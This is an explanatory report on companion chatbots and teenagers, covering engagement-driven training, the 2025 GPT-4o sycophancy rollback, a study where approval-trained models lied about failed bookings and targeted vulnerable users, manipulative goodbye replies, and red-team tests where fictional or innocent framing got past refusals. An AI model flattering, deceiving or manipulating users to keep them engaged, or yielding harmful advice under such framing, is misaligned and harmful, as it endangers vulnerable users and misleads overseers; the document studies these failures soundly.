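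Nie and colleagues also describe safeguards. Automatic classifiers reject unsafe prompts and replies, and a new model must pass a review in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These safeguards limit what a character may write, but the target is still to increase use.

A company can use a measure of engagement to choose between versions of a chatbot, even if it doesn't train the model on that measure. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Meta uses to decide which versions of an assistant to test live. Its core is a classifier that estimates, from a conversation and a reply, whether the user will start a new session within six hours. Meta runs each candidate on 4,832 stored conversations, averages the classifier's scores and combines the average with other information, such as how capable the underlying model is.

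In one set of 113 comparisons, the classifier alone predicted the wrong direction 31 times. The combined tool made no such errors, though it still missed some real effects and predicted others that live tests did not confirm. Meta used the combined tool to choose among versions of the model and to tune the instructions that accompany each conversation, but it still relied on live tests of engagement to decide what to launch.

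The practice extends to mental health products. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method for automatically rewriting a chatbot's instructions, which its developers applied to Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each cycle, they collected conversations, generated new instructions and tested them on users, measuring success mainly by next-day retention. They justify this measure by saying that clinical questionnaires are hard to administer at scale, and that Ash users who engaged more also showed more improvement in depression scores. This is a reasonable argument for keeping people in a treatment that works, but a weaker one for making retention the goal, because people who are getting better may find it easier to keep up a routine.

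These papers cover only a few products. Nie and colleagues call the development of conversational chatbots "largely opaque", and a company that published nothing may have developed its chatbots in a similar way.

### Pleasing users: the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience shows how a chatbot can become harder to leave without anyone intending it. The problem was sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* attributes to training on human approval. A model can get a higher score by improving its answers or by telling raters what they like to hear, and the score does not show which it did.

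On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the new version had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". All of these behaviours are dangerous when the user is a distressed teenager.

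OpenAI says it trains its models by rating their replies with several reward signals and making highly rated replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Persistent memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

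OpenAI did not require its models to pass a test for sycophancy before release. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that the update was known inside OpenAI as HH. Four employees said it stood out in testing partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures than to that objection, which is good evidence that retention influenced the release, but not that OpenAI had trained the model to prolong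 conversations.

The withdrawal did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the restored one. Adam Raine died two weeks before HH came out, so its general release cannot explain his conversations. The March version can account for only the last few weeks of them, and by then he had been confiding in ChatGPT for months.

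### What happens when a model trains on user approval alone

Six months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced a more extreme version of the same effect, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small safety-tuned model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained the model towards the replies that had earned approval and away from those that had not.

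In one set of conversations, the simulated user wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and approved of replies that supported the wish. The model's original training led it to discourage such plans, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them. In another set, a booking failed but the user could not see the error, and the model began replying that the booking had gone through.

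Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The model still produced it, but almost exclusively for that 2%, whom it could identify from details in their background, and everyone else got sensible advice. A company looking at average ratings or a random sample of replies could easily conclude that such a model was safe. The researchers' standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also mostly failed to show the change.

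Attempts at prevention only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy-style conversations, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations helped more, but in the booking task, subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking at all replaced the lies.

The experiment used simulated users and some deliberately artificial scenarios. The profiles of the vulnerable users generally described them as gullible or overdependent, although the result held when the researchers removed that cue. Williams and colleagues also used little besides ratings, whereas OpenAI used them as one signal among several. The result therefore does not show that any commercial chatbot singles out vulnerable teenagers, but it does show that this could happen without anyone intending it, and that most users being satisfied would be poor evidence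 that it was not happening.

### Personas, memory and unprompted messages

An app's design can encourage use even when its model's training does not. A persona turns a series of questions and answers into a relationship or a story, which has no natural stopping point. Users can often write a backstory for their companion, and some companions come with families or mental health conditions.

Chatbot conversations seem to last longer when they turn romantic. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses conversations from heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are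 correlations, and people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn a chat romantic. The correlations still give a company that measures engagement a reason not to discourage romance.

A persona can also mislead people about what they are talking to. *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a man with a cognitive impairment who died after being injured on his way to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was a real person. The chatbot had given him an address.

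A companion chatbot that remembers past conversations is more useful to a teenager, but it is also harder for her to leave when she wants to. If she switches to another app, she has to explain her family, her friends and last month's argument all over again.

Images can also keep people talking. Meta trained its characters to produce images without being asked when an image seemed likely to enrich the conversation, and Nie and colleagues openly describe this as a way to increase engagement.

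Notifications and unprompted messages reach people who have already stopped chatting. The *SB 243* analysis describes chatbots that write things like "I miss you" to users who have gone quiet, and calls this manipulation through guilt. It cites no study of how common these messages are. They are better evidence of a company's intent than most things a chatbot writes, because a language model produces text only when software runs it. Somebody had to program the app to contact inactive users, even if the model generated the exact words. American laws now restrict some of these features for minors.

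### What companions write when users say goodbye

The tactic with the best evidence is used when a user tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in the longest ones. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving, which gives an app a chance to respond.

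The researchers then tested six companion apps, running 200 conversations on each. A language model playing the user exchanged four messages with the companion, then wrote something like "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, implied that leaving would hurt the companion, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

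| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps and excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was a remark such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might make without meaning to manipulate anyone, so a stricter definition of manipulation would have produced a lower figure. Flourish's rate of zero still shows that a companion app can let users leave without using these tactics.

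De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones taken from the audit. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

After a neutral farewell from the chatbot, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. All five manipulative replies kept them longer. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people stayed for 98 seconds, 82 seconds longer than after a neutral farewell, and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, sounds more dramatic than it is because so few people wrote anything after a neutral farewell.

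Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while the pushier replies kept people writing partly because they were angry. Enjoyment did not explain the effect of either. Three-quarters of the people who sent another message after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. This is direct evidence against the assumption behind Chai's labels, because these people kept talking without enjoying the conversation any more than the control group did.

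A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, found that the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship. In a third experiment, people who read an exchange with a clingy or coercive reply were more inclined to stop using the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" message, which was the most effective tactic, did not provoke this reaction.

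All the participants were adults who had been paid to talk to an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes. It is unknown whether teenagers attached to a companion would stay longer, and De Freitas and colleagues name adolescents as a priority for further research. They also leave open whether the replies come from training for engagement, from developers' instructions, or from something the model learned by accident. Characters in romantic fiction often plead with someone not to leave, so a model that imitates fiction might produce such replies without any commercial pressure. Chai, the only company in the audit with a published record of training on whether users continue, had the lowest rate of these replies among the five commercial apps. Its system may have changed since 2023, but the result suggests that a company's methods cannot be reliably inferred from how its chatbot talks.

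### What the companies intended

We know that the developers of Chai, Meta's characters and Ash wanted to increase use, because they published that aim. None of them describes it as keeping people against their will. Irvine and colleagues treated long conversations as a sign of enjoyment, and Ash's developers treated retention as a step towards better mental health. Intent to harm anyone has not been proven in these cases.

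OpenAI's position is less clear. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial among staff. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. That October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

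OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to". This explanation has some merit, because someone who asks one homework question every day counts as a daily user, and OpenAI can gain daily users without making sessions longer. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the April update, likewise presented the flattery as an unintended side effect of trying to be useful and supportive.

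OpenAI has also acted against the wishes of its most attached users. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from users who found the newer model comparatively cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o daily.

But a side effect can be unintended and still foreseeable. In 2020, when Replika was using OpenAI's technology, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders and found some of the replies disturbing. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

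The dispute over Meta is about what it allowed its chatbots to say. In August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the chatbots were allowed to write. It permitted them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

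Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. It seems unlikely that the passages were a simple mistake, because several departments had approved them. But the document described what was acceptable rather than ideal, so it does not show that Meta told its chatbots to flirt with children to keep them talking.

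Reuters also reported a commercial motive, in passages quoted by Common Dreams. Employees linked the rules to Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. These accounts come from insiders rather than documents, but they fit the goal that Nie and colleagues later published.

In January 2026, Horwitz reported that Zuckerberg had blocked curbs on "sex-talking chatbots for minors". Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) reproduces Stone's reply that the story's own evidence contradicted its headline. One document cited in the story recorded Zuckerberg's belief that companions should not have sexually "explicit" conversations with young people. Stone's objection is fair if the headline implies that Zuckerberg wanted no limits, but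 it does not settle whether he resisted limits on romantic conversations that were not explicit, which Meta's written rules had allowed.

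## Why do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

Written rules such as Meta's protect a teenager only if the product enforces them during the conversation. Companies enforce them with several layers of protection, each of which works best on a single, plainly alarming message. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards became less reliable in long exchanges. Its newer models do better on most tests, but one release in 2026 did worse in simulated long conversations. Outside testers have found that a chatbot can also fail within minutes.

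### The layers of protection

The first safeguard is the model's training. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. This training makes a refusal likely but doesn't guarantee one, because the model still calculates each reply from the text it receives.

Classifiers, like the software that scored Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content, form the second layer. OpenAI blocks replies that its classifiers flag as unsafe, with stronger protections for minors. The company must choose what score triggers a block, which is difficult because dangerous messages are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of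 those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 475 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be right. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more people in danger.

The next safeguard is crisis referral. When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT suggests a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. This behaviour depends on the model's training, as refusals do, whereas a pop-up like the one Character.AI added in 2024 can appear whatever the character is writing.

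OpenAI has also started switching some conversations to a different model. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that when its system detected acute distress, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, would take over. The company had found in tests that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system decides whether to switch separately for each message and that the switch is temporary.

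Human review is the last safeguard, and in August 2025 OpenAI described it only for users who seemed to be planning to hurt someone else. Reviewers could ban those users, and the company could contact the police. It did not report self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy, though it has since introduced alerts to parents. Reviewers can also dismiss a flag as low risk, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. Users can report harmful replies themselves, but when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, submitted 20 reports, it heard back about only one, according to its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

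### What changes as a conversation grows

A model continues the text it receives, so a firm refusal fits less well after two hundred warm, agreeable replies than at the start. OpenAI designs its hardest tests around this weakness. In its system card for GPT-5.1, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI described these tests as typically very long conversations containing bad replies from older models. To pass, the new model has to break with what looks like its own earlier behaviour.

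A conversation can also become longer than a model can process at once. The app then has to cut or condense the oldest messages, which might include the one in which a teenager first mentioned suicide.

Fiction also makes it harder to recognize when a user is at risk. A novelist and a suicidal teenager may ask for the same scene in the same words, and a chatbot that refused to write about despair couldn't help with many English assignments. Adam Raine got past some of ChatGPT's warnings by saying he was writing about a character. On a companion app, the conversation is already a story, and after a few weeks the user may no longer make clear whether he is writing about the character or himself.

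Risk can also build up through messages that look harmless one at a time. Suppose a girl mentions that she has stopped going to practice, a few days later that she isn't sleeping, and the following week that she has given her guitar to a friend. Together, these messages would worry anyone, but a classifier that scores each one separately might flag none of them. Choosing a model separately for each message has a similar weakness, because a calmer message could return the conversation to the ordinary model.

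Starting a new chat doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Persistent memory can carry over a pet name, a grievance against a parent or a shared belief, so the new conversation may quickly resemble the old one. But it may not carry over the warning signs that should make the chatbot more careful. In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how to ensure that a statement of suicidal intent in one chat would affect replies in the next.

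### What OpenAI admitted

In the month that Adam's parents sued, OpenAI admitted that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

Even if safeguards never weakened, long conversations would be riskier than short ones because they contain more replies that could be harmful. If each reply has an independent probability *q* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 0.5%, that chance is about 10% after 20 replies and about 80% after 325. Adam eventually received roughly 325 replies a day, by his parents' count. OpenAI's admission is more serious because it means that *q* itself rises as the conversation continues.

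OpenAI's October 2025 results support that reading. The company tested several versions of its models on long conversations in which a user asked for self-harm or suicide instructions. It reported that its October version was safer and that its safety held up better as conversations lengthened. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It did not specify whether that figure applied to individual replies or whole conversations. If it applied to replies, a 5% failure rate would make at least one failure almost certain over a hundred replies.

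### Tests that posed as teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) is the best-known test of this kind. Researchers registered three ChatGPT accounts as American 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on her weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They used the free plan, which ran GPT-4o. On each account, they spent up to two hours sending 20 prepared prompts and following up on some of ChatGPT's suggestions. If ChatGPT refused a question, giving an innocent reason for asking was enough to get an answer.

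The first harmful reply came within two minutes in two of the conversations and within 20 minutes in the third. Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans for it (PBS, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, 2025). In the depressed girl's conversation, the most serious content appeared after 40 minutes or more, but the researchers were asking questions from a list, and the order of those questions may explain this better than any weakening of the safeguards.

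The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, the interface software developers use, and labelled the 1,200 replies by hand. They judged 638 replies (53%) harmful, meaning the replies could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. Of the harmful replies, 47% offered a follow-up.

GPT-4o failed more than half the time even though each of those prompts was sent with no conversation before it. The prompts were, however, designed to be harmful. The API test is also weak evidence about protections for minors, because the replies did not come through the accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Some replies, such as those about getting drunk, would be less alarming if an adult had asked.

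The most useful comparison of short and long conversations comes from Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), produced with psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. The testers used teen accounts for ChatGPT running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI, with parental controls or supervision on for the first two. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an ordinary account because Anthropic requires its users to be adults. The scenarios covered 13 mental health conditions and drew on the psychiatrists' experience with patients. The testers judged the replies using two questions from the duty of care in medicine, which were whether the person could be in danger and what reasonable steps would help prevent harm.

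When a tester referred explicitly to suicide in an isolated exchange, all four chatbots generally gave crisis resources and encouraged the user to contact a trusted adult. They did much worse when symptoms emerged gradually over a longer conversation. One tester described symptoms of psychosis to Gemini and then claimed to have invented a tool that predicted the future. Gemini responded enthusiastically and asked how the tool worked. Meta AI at first recognised that vomiting after meals could be a sign of disordered eating, but dropped the subject when the tester blamed an upset stomach.

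Claude was the partial exception. It connected a tester's impulsive decisions with her trouble concentrating, and its replies became more insistent as the conversation went on. This suggests that a longer conversation can make a chatbot more careful, since it contains more evidence that something is wrong. Claude still made mistakes, such as treating signs of an eating disorder as a digestive complaint. The assessment illustrates these patterns with transcripts, which make the failures easy to understand but give little idea of how often they occur.

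Parents Together tested Character.AI with extended role-play like that of real users, but its total count of harms does not show whether they became more frequent as each conversation continued.

Differences between products can be larger than the effect of length. Ryan Brewster and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that companion chatbots handled simulated adolescent health emergencies worse than general-purpose chatbots did. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time, and that only Claude reliably discouraged the attacks.

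The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), a Canadian study, tried 420 multi-step attacks, in which a user works towards harmful content over several messages. The rate of harmful replies ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system to about two-thirds on the most permissive. The Observatory notes that every app built on a model inherits that model's basic level of safety. A companion app's developer therefore makes a safety decision when choosing a model supplier.

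### Fixed tests and simulated conversations

OpenAI now publishes results for two kinds of test. In a fixed test, the chatbot receives a stored conversation and a grader checks only the chatbot's final reply. In a simulated conversation, another program plays a difficult user, adapting to what the chatbot writes, and the grader checks every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports how often replies about self-harm complied with the company's policies.

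| Self-harm test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general standards | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Fixed, under-18 standards | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Simulated conversations | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The rows use different conversations and count failures differently, so score differences between rows mean little. Comparing the models within each row is more informative. On the fixed tests, the new models did about as well as the one they replaced. But in simulated conversations, the share of replies that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

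OpenAI acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant. It released the models anyway and reported that trials with real users had not shown an increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. It promised to investigate why the two sets of results differed.

### What companies have fixed

Chatbots have improved most clearly in how they reply to explicit statements of suicidal intent. Common Sense Media's testers found these replies much better than in earlier versions of all four chatbots. OpenAI's October 2025 update raised GPT-5's score on more than 1,000 difficult self-harm and suicide conversations from 77% to 91%. Replies about eating disorders have been weaker. On the fixed under-18 test, GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable replies 63.5% of the time in June 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 80.8%. About a fifth of its replies still failed, though OpenAI picks unusually hard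 cases for these tests.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to deal with risk that builds up gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which a specially trained model writes and ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. They address the danger that ChatGPT's ordinary memory will preserve its relationship with a user but omit earlier warning signs.

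OpenAI reported that its May updates increased the rate of safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread across separate conversations. It did not give the starting rates, but a success rate that rose by 50% cannot have started above two-thirds, or it would now exceed 100%. The earlier system must therefore have failed in at least a third of these deliberately hard long conversations. Months earlier, OpenAI had estimated more than 95% reliability on a different set of long conversations, so a good score on one set is weak evidence about another.

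GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it also improved significantly in conversations where no single message revealed the user's intent, and did better on all six under-18 tests. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors in simulated conversations. OpenAI has given free users and subscribers different default models, so a teenager on a free plan may not be using the model with the best results.

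The under-18 scores also assume that OpenAI's protections for minors are switched on. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* notes that it is unclear how well the company detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age.

Independent repeats are less encouraging, though they cover older models. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU online safety programme, described a repeat of the *Fake Friend* questions on GPT-5. It found that 53% of GPT-5's replies were harmful, compared with 43% for the older model, and that 99% invited the user to continue. *Fake Friend* itself reported 53% for the older model, not 43%, so the comparison probably used different prompts or a new run of that model. The Center also plans to test GPT-6.

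Chatbots built for mental health have not reliably solved the problem either. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes more than 3,100 exchanges that researchers and Stanford psychiatrists conducted with five AI therapy apps. They found that the apps were frequently no safer than general-purpose chatbots, but they also identified a safer design.

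### Do simulated teenagers behave like real ones?

Researchers who pose as teenagers usually want to find failures, so they ask for harmful material more directly and persistently than most teenagers would. The failure rates they report therefore don't measure how often real teenagers get harmful replies. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, of all ages, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A test in which every user is in crisis shows how a chatbot responds to that small group.

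In other ways, these tests may be too easy for the chatbots to pass. The *Fake Friend* accounts were new and each conversation lasted at most two hours, whereas Adam and Sewell had been talking to their chatbots for months. No tester had a real attachment to the chatbot or a long history stored in its memory. If safeguards weaken with length and familiarity, these short tests will miss some of the worst failures.

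OpenAI's simulated users have a similar limitation, because they are programs built to be difficult. The difference between its simulation and live-trial results in August 2026 could mean that the simulations were unrealistic, or that the live trials missed some failures, since subtle warning signs are hard to detect automatically among millions of ordinary messages. Judging the replies is also difficult, as the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

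Tests with simulated teenagers are useful mainly for showing what a company could have discovered by looking. Researchers with ordinary accounts and a list of questions found serious failures in an afternoon, and OpenAI has far more data and can test a model before anyone uses it. The simulated tests cannot show what happens to a teenager after talking to a chatbot. Common Sense Media did not examine whether young people follow a chatbot's advice to seek help, or how talking to one affects their mental health over time.

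## Does heavy use harm teenagers, or do troubled teenagers use chatbots more?

People who use chatbots heavily tend to have worse mental health than people who don't. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on adolescents and found links between problematic use and depression, anxiety, loneliness and poor sleep. Chatbots may cause these problems, as the families suing chatbot companies believe, or unhappy teenagers may turn to chatbots more. The little research that has followed teenagers over time favours the second explanation.

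### Four explanations for the same link

If a 15-year-old boy talks to a companion chatbot for three hours a night and is more depressed than his classmates, the chatbot may have made him depressed, by replacing sleep and time with friends or by agreeing with his bleakest thoughts. Or he may have become depressed first, lost interest in company, and turned to a chatbot because he couldn't face talking to anyone else. Bullying, or a parent who belittles him, could have caused both his depression and his chatbot use. The chatbot could also harm him but help another boy, and the average effect would then be wrong for both. More than one of these explanations can be true, since a lonely teenager might seek out a chatbot and become lonelier by using it.

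Some evidence suggests that distress leads to longer use. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) analyzed about 3,200 conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot app. Conversations in which the user mentioned being lonely lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the rest. *I am here for you* (2025) found that chatbots with a warm, relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

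Emotional abuse could plausibly cause both anxiety and dependence on AI. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who had experienced more emotional abuse were both more anxious and more dependent on AI. The study measured everything at one time, so it can't show what caused what, but researchers who didn't account for abuse might easily blame AI for the anxiety.

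Heavy chatbot use and depression can be strongly linked even if chatbots do no harm. In a hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, 200 are depressed, and chatbots have no effect on anyone's mood. If 30% of the depressed pupils and 10% of the others are heavy chatbot users, the heavy users include 60 depressed pupils and 80 others. That means 43% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 16% of the other pupils.

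### What would tell them apart

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Use causes distress | Teenagers whom researchers randomly assign to cut down end up happier than those who carry on as before |
| Distress causes use | Distress rises before use does, and cutting down makes little difference |
| Something else causes both | The link disappears among teenagers with similar families, schools and earlier mental health |
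| Effects differ by person | A trial finds benefit in some groups and harm in others, even if the average is close to zero |

Random assignment is the most reliable way to test whether heavy use harms teenagers, because it breaks the connection between how troubled people are and how much they use a chatbot. No ethics committee would let researchers assign a depressed 14-year-old to three hours a night with a companion. But researchers could ask heavy users to cut down, or give a random half of users a version without some feature, such as pleas to stay when the user says goodbye. Chai and Meta already assign users to different versions at random and measure how much they talk. These tests would also produce evidence about wellbeing if the companies asked users how they were feeling.

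Studies that follow the same people over time provide the next best evidence. If distress usually comes before heavy use, it is harder to argue that the use caused the distress. Timing doesn't rule out a common cause, however. For example, bullying might make a teenager withdraw to a chatbot in March and become depressed in June.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a randomised trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The participants were about 40 years old on average, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation.

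The three versions of the chatbot used text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive voice designed to be emotionally engaging. Some participants could discuss anything. Others received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

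Across all nine conditions, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year might have caused them.

In the result that drew most attention, participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, depended more on the chatbot and showed more problematic use. These associations held after the researchers adjusted for each person's earlier score on the same questionnaire. The association was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, and weaker for loneliness, at 0.03.

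That finding is a correlation because the researchers randomised only the version of ChatGPT and the topic, while participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from one minute to 28. If two women started the month equally lonely, one might separate from her husband in the second week, start talking to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a night, and finish the month much lonelier. Her data would link long conversations with loneliness, although the separation caused both. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start would not account for the separation, because it came later.

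The comparisons between versions have a subtler problem, because they adjust for time spent, which the version itself affected. For a given amount of time, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, though many would expect the opposite from a more human-like chatbot. But text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice 6.2. Someone who talked for six minutes was therefore unusually keen for a text user but ordinary for a user of the engaging voice, so comparing people with equal time partly undoes the randomisation. Fang and colleagues also found that the advantages of voice faded with longer daily use, but that result has the same weakness.

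The trial's heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Adam Raine's parents say he was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, about eight times as long. Even a clean result from this trial would provide little evidence about a teenager who uses a chatbot that much.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Experiments have found that talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, adults spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot or another person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. Loneliness scores fell about as much among the 54 people who talked to a chatbot (33.5 to 26.8) as among the 46 who talked to a person (38.4 to 31.3), though these groups were small. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits because they failed a comprehension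 check, but the results were similar when those who had failed its most confusing question were included.

In a second experiment, 314 adults completed a week of talking to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day. They were less lonely after each session than before it, and less lonely after their sessions than a control group of 362 people who only filled in a daily questionnaire. But loneliness in the control group fell at a similar rate over the week, so there was no clear evidence that the chatbot's benefit built up from one day to the next.

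Longer use may not help on average. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 participants either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the view that companions are inherently addictive, though a companion assigned by researchers may be less appealing than one a person has chosen.

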